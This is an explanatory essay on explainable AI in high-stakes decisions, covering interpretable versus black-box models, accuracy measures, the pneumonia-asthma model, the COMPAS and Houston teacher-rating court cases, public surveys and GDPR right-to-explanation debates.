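# Explaining high-stakes AI decisions, and whether interpretable models must be less accurate

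## What is a black-box model, and what would explaining it involve?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the workings or outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It matters most for high-stakes decisions, which seriously affect a person's health, liberty, income or access to services. Examples include whether a bank lends, whether a judge grants bail and which treatment a doctor picks. Computer models now inform many such decisions, and some of those models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow their reasoning. Some researchers build explanations for black boxes after the fact. Others would replace black boxes with models that people can understand, and much of the dispute is about whether such models have to be less accurate.

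### A model small enough to read

A predictive model is a rule that takes known facts about a case, its inputs, and returns an estimate of something unknown. Take an invented lender that wants to know how likely an applicant is to default, that is, to fail to repay. Its model has two inputs, high debt and a short job history, and returns a risk:

| | Longer job history | Short job history |
|---|---|---|
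| Debt not high | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| High debt | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.30. Anybody can read the whole model off these four cells. Either problem alone doubles the risk and the applicant still gets the loan; the two together multiply it by five and lead to a refusal. (A threshold well below one half makes sense for a lender, because one default usually costs more than one repaid loan earns.)

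Lenders get such numbers by training. A training algorithm takes records of past loans, including how each one ended, and searches a family of possible models for the one that fits the records best. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes out one version of that search, for models made of if-then conditions:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} 1_{[f \text{ gets training case } i \text{ wrong}]} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f) \right)$$

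Here *f* is a candidate model from the family, and *n* is the number of training cases. The sum gives the share of training cases that the candidate gets wrong. The last term penalizes size, counted for example in conditions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.01, an extra condition is worth adding only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. The penalty pushes the search towards sparsity, the use of few inputs, rules or terms. Many training methods have no such penalty.

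A good fit to past records is, by itself, weak evidence that a model will work on new cases. A model with enough capacity can fit those records perfectly by memorizing every applicant's outcome, yet be useless for the next applicant. So developers hold back some of the records during training and test the model on them afterwards. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a large survey of the field from December 2019 by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, explains that every model has limits on where it carries over, and that testing is meant to find them. Testing reveals only some of these limits, because the held-back cases usually come from the same source as the training cases. Rudin points out that a medical model's accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital just changes its x-ray equipment.

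### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy, in the broad sense, is how well a model predicts cases outside its training data. The simplest measure is the share of those cases it predicts correctly. The loan model shows why people often want a second measure.

Suppose the lender tests the model on 1,000 held-back applicants: 600 with neither problem, 150 with high debt only, 150 with a short job history only, and 100 with both. If they default at exactly the rates in the table, 170 of them default. If we count a refusal as a prediction of default, the model is right about 50 of the 100 people it would refuse and 780 of the 900 it would accept, or 83 percent overall. A model that cannot distinguish between applicants and predicts that everybody repays is also right about 830 people, or 83 percent.

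The two models differ in AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here, someone who defaulted) above a random negative one (someone who repaid), with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The everybody-repays model ties every pair, so it gets 0.5. The four-cell table gets about 0.68.

AUC is also limited, because it depends only on the order of the cases. If every risk in the table were halved, the AUC would stay at 0.68, but the highest risk would be 0.25 and the lender would refuse nobody. Rudin lists half a dozen other measures in use, so anyone claiming that one model is "more accurate" than another needs to specify the measure.

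### Five kinds of model

A points score gives whole-number points for facts about a case, adds them up, and converts the total into a risk. The loan model, for example, gives one point for high debt and one for a short job history, then converts totals of 0, 1 and 2 into risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. Rudin presents a five-item score for predicting whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Its items include one point for release between the ages of 18 and 24 and minus one for release at 40 or older. Totals range from −1, a risk of 11.9 percent, to 4, a risk of 95.3 percent. An algorithm chose both the items and the points from data, although the score looks like one a probation officer might have written.

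Businesses also use points scores every day. SCHUFA, the credit bureau most people in Germany go to for a credit report, now rates consumers from 100 to 999 points on twelve criteria. According to PwC Legal, a record with no payment disruptions earns 264 of those points.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. The loan tree's questions are about debt and then job history, and its four leaves give the four risks. A rule list is similar, but it is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first matching rule determines the prediction. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Trees and lists are readable only when they are small, and Rudin warns that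 older training methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

An additive model adds up one curve for each input. Each curve is plotted separately, so a person can see how the risk changes with age, for example. For a yes-or-no input, the curve is a single step. In the loan example, the risk starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.10 for high debt and 0.10 for a short job history, which gives 0.30 for an applicant with both, but the table lists 0.50. An extra term for the pair supplies the missing 0.20, and some additive models allow a few such terms.

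A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. In a random forest, each tree trains on its own random sample of the records, and the forest averages the results. In boosting, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A person can read any single tree but can't keep the combined effect of hundreds in mind.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming in by its own weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function (replacing negative totals with zero, for instance) and sends the result to the next layer. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues described deep networks as having hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and the largest are now far larger. In general no single weight represents debt or job history, so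 a reader would learn almost nothing from a printout of the weights.

### Too complex, or secret

People use the phrase "black box" for two separate problems. Rudin distinguishes a function "too complicated for any human to comprehend" from one that is proprietary, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines the term the same way. A model can have one problem without the other. If the invented lender keeps its four-cell table secret, the model is a black box to every applicant, even though they could easily understand the table if they saw it. A large network is still a black box to everyone, including its builders, even if a laboratory publishes all its weights.

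COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, seems to be secret but not very complex. Human experts designed it without a standard machine learning algorithm, and it takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could interpret the formula if the company released it. Outsiders cannot confirm this, because the formula is a trade secret.

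Researchers know which inputs a complicated but published model uses and what form it has, and they can study it piece by piece. With a simple but secret model, they may not even be able to submit test cases. Rudin adds that an owner who wants to keep a model secret has a reason to complicate it, because competitors could easily reverse-engineer a very sparse formula.

Publishing how a model works removes the secrecy but doesn't make the model simpler, so SCHUFA had to change two things about its credit score. Critics had long called the older calculation over-complicated and opaque, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*, and a new one replaced it in March 2026. To reduce complexity, the new score uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 data points. To address secrecy, SCHUFA discloses how many points each criterion brings. The company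 calls the result the world's first completely transparent credit score. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?* reported that around 25 percent of the companies that had used the old industry scores had switched, and forecast about 50 percent by the end of 2026.

### Reading a model and explaining one afterwards

Suppose the invented lender replaces its table with a large neural network. The network takes in all forty yes-or-no fields on the application form. For each of the 1,000 test applicants, it returns exactly the same risk as the table, so its accuracy and AUC are also the same.

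People can know less about the network than about the table. If the network had only two inputs, anyone with access could try all four combinations, write down the answers and recover the table. Forty fields allow about a trillion combinations. The test covered at most 1,000 of these, and reading the weights doesn't show whether the network handles the rest sensibly. An applicant with an unusual mix of answers might get a risk of 0.45 for no reason anyone at the bank could name.

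The four-cell table is an interpretable model, which means people can understand it directly from its own form (many surveys call such models transparent). When the lender refuses someone, the table shows the reasons. High debt and a short job history together put the risk at 0.50, and either one alone would have put it at 0.20. A counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to change, can also be read straight from the table. The applicant would have got the loan if the debt had not been high.

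For the network, the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Rudin describes the most common form as a second model meant to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. One way to build it is to change fields on the form, record how the output changes, and fit a small, readable model to the results. This may recover the four cells, or it may only yield "refused because of high debt", which is true but doesn't tell an applicant why a colleague with the same debt and a longer job history got a loan. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. The table is both the model and the explanation, so fidelity isn't in question.

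The line between interpretable models and other models is not sharp. Rudin declines to give an all-purpose definition, but says that an interpretable model usually has constraints on its form that make it useful to someone or keep it consistent with known facts about the domain. For instance, a lender might require that the predicted risk never fall as debt rises. Sparsity is often a good guide to interpretability for tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns where each column has a meaning, such as age or income, because people can handle only about seven items at once. Sparsity is no guide for photographs, because a short list of pixels would explain nothing.

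### How XAI became a named field

Work on explaining computer reasoning began long before the acronym XAI was coined. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the American military's research agency, cites examples going back to 1975. Early AI systems reasoned in logical steps over symbols that people could more or less read, so a system could print its steps as raw material for an explanation. Those systems were expensive to build and brittle in practice. The machine learning methods that replaced them build their own internal representations, and DARPA attributed the problem of explainability partly to AI's success.

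According to DARPA's programme web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, researchers were to produce more explainable models while keeping prediction accuracy high, and to enable users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. For trust to be appropriate, a good explanation should sometimes make a user trust the system less. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his slides for prospective bidders, programme manager Gunning (2016) listed questions that a user would want to ask a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" He planned to judge explanations partly by users' ratings and partly by harder tests of whether people could predict what the system would do next and whether they did their own task better.

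DARPA's intended user was someone who works with the system. The call describes an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up a recommendation, and an operator deciding how to use an autonomous vehicle or other system on future missions. A refused loan applicant is a different audience, because they never chose the system and may want to contest its output.

The call described three strategies. "Deep explanation" meant altering neural networks so that they learn features people can understand. "Interpretable models" meant training more structured models from the start, such as the lender's table. "Model induction" meant experimenting on any model from outside to infer an approximate, explainable one, such as the second model fitted to the lender's network. DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain, so it wanted all three. Gunning expected roughly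 eight to twelve teams to build systems over four years from May 2017, at $800,000 to $2 million a year each.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of scholarly literature, for works whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned XAI, explainable artificial intelligence or interpretable artificial intelligence. They found some interest in interpretable AI throughout the period from 2012 to December 2019, but a steep rise in work on explanation techniques only from 2017. Such a search tracks the use of these terms as much as the amount of research. Rudin dates research on understandable models at least as far back as the early 1990s, and notes that a huge number of the papers have neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" in the title.

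## Why do high-stakes decisions create a demand for explanations?

The usual argument for explaining high-stakes decisions starts from the harm errors can do. When a model wrongly rates a defendant as dangerous or a patient as safe, someone can lose their liberty or their life, whereas a bad film recommendation only wastes an evening. But this harm alone is only a reason to want accurate models. The case for explanations also depends on three other claims: good test results can hide serious errors, the people affected often cannot opt out, and nobody can contest a decision or assign responsibility for it without knowing the reasons.

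### What test results leave out

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when developers can't fully translate a problem into something a computer can optimize. The invented lender's model is trained to predict defaults. The lender also wants to treat applicants fairly, but its idea of fairness may be too abstract to write into the training objective. Even if it adds protections for specific groups, the data may contain biases that nobody thought to look for, which an explanation could help people notice.

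Incompleteness in this sense is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify uncertainty about a missile's position and reason with it, but they can't quantify the effect of something they left out. Safety is a common example, because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Sometimes the objective is a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system optimizes cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the drugs. Two goals, such as privacy and prediction quality, may also conflict without anyone knowing in advance how much of one to give up for the other. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include scientific understanding, where people want knowledge but can't fully state what knowledge is.

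They also say that nobody needs an explanation when bad results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. One of their examples is aircraft collision avoidance, where an error could kill hundreds of people. So on this account, high stakes create a need for explanations only when developers have not fully specified the problem or proved the system in use.

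### Contesting a decision

People can easily ignore a film recommendation, but a defendant can't choose a different court, and someone who needs social housing can't easily get it elsewhere. They need to be able to challenge mistakes, which is hard without knowing the reasons for a decision. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, describes a case from the files of the Dutch data protection authority. A man named Jason asked a housing organization for the data it held on him and discovered that an automated selection step had excluded him from viewings because it had miscalculated his income.

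To have something to dispute, Jason needed to know only that the software had his income wrong, not how the whole system worked. That fact also helps to assign responsibility, because it places the fault in the income calculation rather than, say, in the allocation rules or with a member of staff. Without it, the software's supplier and the housing organization could each blame the other.

### Who wants to know what

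*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), a survey of explainable AI, gives four reasons for wanting explanations, of which only the first, justification, has much to do with the person affected by the decision. An organization may need to justify a particular result to that person or to a regulator. Operators want control, so that they can spot and correct flaws quickly. Developers can improve a model more easily if they know why it produces its outputs. Scientists may learn from a model that has picked up a pattern they missed.

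Barredo Arrieta and colleagues start from the audiences instead and distinguish five. Domain experts who use a model, such as doctors and insurance agents, want to know whether to trust it and may hope to learn from it. People affected by its decisions want to understand their situation and check that the decision was fair. Regulators want to certify that the model complies with the law. Managers care about compliance too, and also want to understand what their company's systems do. Data scientists, developers and product owners want to make the product work better. The survey matches nine goals to these audiences:

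| Goal | What an explanation should help people do | Main audiences |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Judge whether the model will act as intended | Domain experts, affected people |
| Causality | Find relationships that may be causal and are worth testing | Domain experts, managers, regulators |
| Transferability | See where the model will and won't carry over | Domain experts, data scientists |
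| Informativeness | Relate the model's output to the decision they face | Everyone |
| Confidence | Judge how stable and reliable the model is | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators |
| Fairness | Check the data and the results for bias | Affected people, regulators |
| Accessibility | Take part in improving the model without being experts | Product owners, managers, affected people |
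| Interactivity | Adjust the model and interact with it | Domain experts, affected people |
| Privacy awareness | Find out what personal information the model has captured | Affected people, regulators |

Research has concentrated on some of these goals far more than others. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list more than 100 works under informativeness, but only 14 under fairness and one under privacy awareness. The second most common goal is transferability, which mostly concerns experts and data scientists. Much of the moral case for XAI is about people who are denied a loan or a job, but relatively few of the papers seem to focus on them.

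One explanation is unlikely to serve all five audiences. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a rejected applicant wants the reasons for one decision, while someone looking for bias wants the general pattern. A doctor at the bedside needs to understand an explanation quickly, but someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it.

### A pneumonia model that got asthma backwards

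The best-known example of a hidden error comes from a large American health care project of the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. This would save money and be safer for the low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

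*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Another method, which learned if-then rules, was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

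*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account of the project, describes how the team took this rule to the doctors at the next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the model would therefore have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

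Testing on held-back patients could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care as the ones in the training data. The prediction that asthma lowers risk was correct for them, so fixing the model would, if anything, have reduced its AUC.

The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma error in the neural networks, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatics, but they were more worried about errors they hadn't found. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Nobody could check this by reading the networks' weights. So the researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them correct it by changing one weight.

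Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They trained five models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 |
| Boosting (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 |
| Additive model, one term per input | 0.8542 |
| Additive model with ten extra terms for pairs of inputs | 0.8576 |

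The differences are small, but the two additive models did best. The comparison does not include a neural network. On the same dataset, the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the best additive model. So for these patients, choosing an interpretable model probably didn't reduce accuracy once researchers had a good enough method. The 1990s project lacked such a method and did lose accuracy. The loss was much larger on the first dataset, where the gap was 0.09, and Caruana and colleagues did not revisit that dataset.

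Caruana and colleagues' best model has 56 terms, each of which they can plot. It also learned that asthma lowers risk, and it gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but reading the model can't confirm this, so they would have to investigate before removing the terms.

Whether such a pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under existing care. The same model, with the same test score, becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to change that care.

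The obstacle in this example was complexity. The researchers had trained the neural networks themselves and had full access to them.

### Loomis and the COMPAS score

Eric Loomis faced nearly the opposite problem, because COMPAS is secret but probably not very complex.

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The judge received a report in which Loomis had high COMPAS scores for three risks: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and reoffending violently. The report included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision,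 when he ruled out probation. He imposed two sentences totaling six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis appealed on due process grounds, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Courts must sentence people based on accurate information, and he argued that he couldn't check a score's accuracy without knowing how COMPAS weighs its inputs. Northpointe, the developer, had disclosed so little that the two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought gender counted as a risk factor, while the state said it only determined which group a person was compared with.

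In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis. The justices reasoned that he had seen the same report as the trial judge, could check the 21 questions and answers it listed about his record, including his twelve previous arrests, and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. This is only a partial answer, because Loomis could confirm the number of arrests but could not tell whether COMPAS gave them a sensible weight. The justices also found that the trial judge had given the scores little or no weight, since he said he would have imposed the same sentence without them.

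The ruling restricts how Wisconsin judges can use COMPAS. They may consider a score, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it must not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely stay in the community. Judges must state other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report must also carry written cautions, including that the company has invoked trade secrecy, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. The caution about secrecy seems hard for a judge to use, because knowing that the weights are secret doesn't help a judge work out whether the score is too high or too low.

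Justice Abrahamson agreed with the outcome, but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court was partly responsible, because it had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether a sentencing court violates due process by relying on a proprietary score that the defendant can't challenge. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

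### Houston's teacher ratings

That same year, a federal court in Texas took a harder line on secret scores. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly on the growth in their students' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software called EVAAS, which compares the average growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. To turn a score into a rating, it first divides the score by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it is:

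$$\text{Teacher Gain Index} = \frac{\text{EVAAS score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. Suppose a teacher has a score of −3.00 and a standard error of 1.50. The index is exactly −2.00, which is in the second-lowest category. If a data-entry mistake lowered the score to −3.02, the index would be about −2.01 and the teacher would fall into the lowest category.

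Such errors mattered because the district acted on the scores. In 2012 it made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of retaining no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017). SAS would not reveal its code to the teachers or the district, which never audited the scores.

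In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' main due process claim go forward. He relied on a case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over a drug test and couldn't arrange a second test because their urine samples no longer existed. An appeal court overturned the dismissals. Houston's teachers similarly could not recalculate their scores, and neither could the union's expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher would get. Smith did not order SAS to disclose its trade secrets. He wrote that if a public agency bases high-stakes employment decisions on a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact.

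The district argued that the score was only one factor, much as Wisconsin's justices had found in Loomis's case. Smith didn't believe it, because he doubted that any hearing officer would feel free to ignore the score when the district had an official goal of removing 85 percent of the teachers with ineffective ratings. This probably explains most of the difference between the two rulings.

Secrecy was the main obstacle to checking teachers' scores in Houston, but complexity contributed. A teacher could not have checked a score with the code alone, because the calculation also needs the results of other teachers' students. The district admitted that correcting one teacher's score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everybody, which might change all the other teachers' reports.

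Smith rejected the teachers' remaining claims, including that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them, because the constitution allows governments to use crude methods. In the due process claim, he used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had calculated the score correctly from the right data, not that the score measures good teaching. A district could apparently satisfy him by fully disclosing a formula that measures teaching poorly.

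The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The American Federation of Teachers, a national union, said the settlement effectively ended the use of value-added scores to dismiss Houston's teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. One plaintiff, Daniel Santos, was an award-winning teacher whom EVAAS had rated ineffective.

### Aspirin, lithium and human judges

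In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher London (2019) argues that critics of black boxes overrate explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilize patients' moods without being sure why it works. For London, good evidence that a drug works is enough to justify prescribing it. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible causal explanation isn't worth much by itself. If a black box diagnoses a disease more accurately than any interpretable model, insisting on the interpretable model means that some patients will go without a correct diagnosis. London would rather have developers carefully validate a system for a specific task.

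This comes close to the exemption that Doshi-Velez and Kim make for systems with a solid record in real use, but the pneumonia networks had no such record. Evidence for aspirin comes from people who took it, whereas the networks were evaluated on patients whom doctors had treated in the usual way. That evidence couldn't show what would happen once hospitals began sending people home on a network's advice. The project was working towards the equivalent of a drug trial, in which hospitals would act on the predictions, but its members decided that it was too risky to start one with a model they could not inspect. Someone can agree with London about validated systems and still want an interpretable model before validation.

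Consent matters too. A patient can usually turn down lithium, while Loomis had no way to turn down his risk score.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that people hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. Human decisions come from brains nobody can read, and people are often mistaken about their own motives. When a judge gives reasons, people accept an account of her beliefs and goals without asking about her brain activity. The researchers would ask a machine for the same sort of account rather than a full description of its inner workings.

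That seems right as a limit on what to demand, but Loomis and the teachers mostly asked for things that human decision-makers do provide. In Wisconsin, a judge who sentences someone without explaining why commits an error that a higher court can correct. Texas law lets a teacher facing dismissal cross-examine every adverse witness. A judge's stated reasons may differ from the real ones, but they are still useful because a higher court can compare them with the facts and the law, whereas COMPAS gave Loomis a bar chart.

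Smith arguably applied a double standard when he asked whether teachers could reproduce their scores, since no court would ask the same about a head teacher's opinion. A decent reason for treating the two differently is that anyone with the code and the data can rerun a calculation, unlike a head teacher's impression of a lesson.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that people need to know how institutions make decisions in order to look after their own interests, because they live under institutions that have power over them and that they can't realistically leave, such as the labour market. Knowing the rules in advance helps them plan and present themselves well, and knowing the reasons afterwards lets them object to a mistake or an unfair rule. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy. The argument doesn't depend on how accurate the decisions are, so on this view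 even a lender that predicted every default correctly would owe its applicants an explanation.

Her argument fits loans and jobs better than emergency medicine, because someone having a stroke has little opportunity to plan around a diagnostic system's rules. Her argument also leaves open how much accuracy an institution should give up to explain itself, if it has to give up any.

### What the public wants

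In April 2025, the research firm Invior surveyed members of its citizens' panel for the Dutch data protection authority, which published the results in April 2026. PPC Land reports that 19 percent of the 1,480 respondents said an organization had made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain why. Their examples included job rejections, blocked accounts, fines and refused loans. Of these people, 44 percent complained to the organization and 5 percent contacted the authority. Another 39 percent never complained, and almost a third of those did not know they could.

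The 19 percent is not a reliable measure of how often algorithmic decisions go unexplained. The question was about organizations, so some of the decisions may have involved no software. Only 15 percent of the 10,000 panel members who received the questionnaire completed it, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

Respondents were also much more likely to suspect an algorithm in advertising than in hiring or housing. When they read about someone who shops for party supplies and then sees advertisements for them, 87 percent thought that algorithmic processing of personal data was the probable cause. The figure was 39 percent for a job applicant rejected by several large companies in a row, and 36 percent for a housing applicant who never gets to view a property. People who don't suspect that software played a part in a decision are unlikely to ask how it worked, so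 complaints probably understate the demand for explanations in hiring and housing.

Unlike the Dutch survey, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) measured what people would give up for an explanation. In seven studies with 2,475 participants in total, the researchers asked how much it mattered that people could understand an AI system's decisions in various real-world applications. Participants valued interpretability at different levels of accuracy and autonomy, and considered it more important when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. When interpretability came at the expense of accuracy, participants tended to put accuracy first, especially under those same conditions.

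High stakes seem to make people want both more explanation and more accuracy, and if they have to choose, they tend to prefer accuracy. This complicates any argument that goes directly from high stakes to a need for explanations.

Participants in such studies usually answer after reading a short description. For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) instead held two five-day citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members of the public. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions, and voted for the one they preferred in each of four scenarios. They favoured accuracy in the two medical scenarios, diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients. In the recruitment and criminal justice scenarios, they valued explanations as much as accuracy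 or more.

Jurors who favoured accuracy cited the effect of decisions on individuals and society, and more efficient services. Those who favoured explanations said that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that they would make bias easier for humans to detect and correct. These reasons fit the domains fairly well. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation in the next application. Doctors usually find out whether a patient had a stroke, but employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done, so it is hard to say what 95 percent accuracy in hiring would mean.

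Thirty-six people is a small sample, and the votes could have gone differently if the researchers had made the gaps in accuracy larger or smaller. The researchers also created the trade-off that the jurors and survey participants faced. Their answers show how much accuracy people might sacrifice for an explanation, but not whether a hospital or an employer would have to ask them to make that sacrifice.

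## What explanations does the law require?

In the European Union, people who want reasons for an automated decision rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since May 2018. Its articles don't mention explaining a decision, and lawyers argued for years about whether they imply a right to an explanation. The EU's highest court decided in February 2025 that they do. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before the GDPR, though usually in less detail.

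### The argument over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

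That list does not include an explanation. Recital 71 does include one alongside the other safeguards, and one of its examples of such decisions is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. But recitals are introductory remarks that courts use to interpret the articles, and they create no duties by themselves.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 are binding but vaguer. They entitle people to know that automated decision-making is taking place, and to get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the consequences the organization expects for them. Under Articles 13 and 14, organizations must provide this information without being asked, whether they collect the data from the person or elsewhere. Under Article 15, the person can ask for it, including after the decision.

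In 2016 the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the new EU law would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the model's inputs relate to its predictions.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. Only recital 71 clearly provided for the second. The European Parliament had proposed requiring an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out. Organizations give the information under Articles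 13 and 14 before any decision exists, so it can only describe the system in general. Article 15 has the same wording, so it presumably covers the same information.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation are separate. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, anyone with a full description of it can work out why it produced a particular result. This is clearly true of the invented lender's four-cell table, but it helps little with the lender's neural network, because nobody can make sense of the network's weights.

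Wachter and her colleagues had the stronger argument about the wording and history of Article 22, but under their reading, the right to contest a decision would have little practical value.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice settled most of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It argued in court that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more, and lost in 2019.

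CK still didn't get an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, even though it had told CK nothing new. She took the city to Vienna's administrative court, where a court-appointed expert listed what the agency should disclose: her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

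The Vienna court had good reason to worry about whether the agency's explanation could be checked. The information CK received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, yet the operator refused her based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month. She could have understood the explanation fully without learning why she was refused.

The Court of Justice paused CK's case while it decided one about SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the judges ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. If they had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company might have owed anyone an explanation, because the lender could say it didn't know how the bureau calculated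 the score and the bureau could say it hadn't refused anybody. The Vienna court did not withdraw its questions after the ruling, because the judges had not specified what an explanation should contain.

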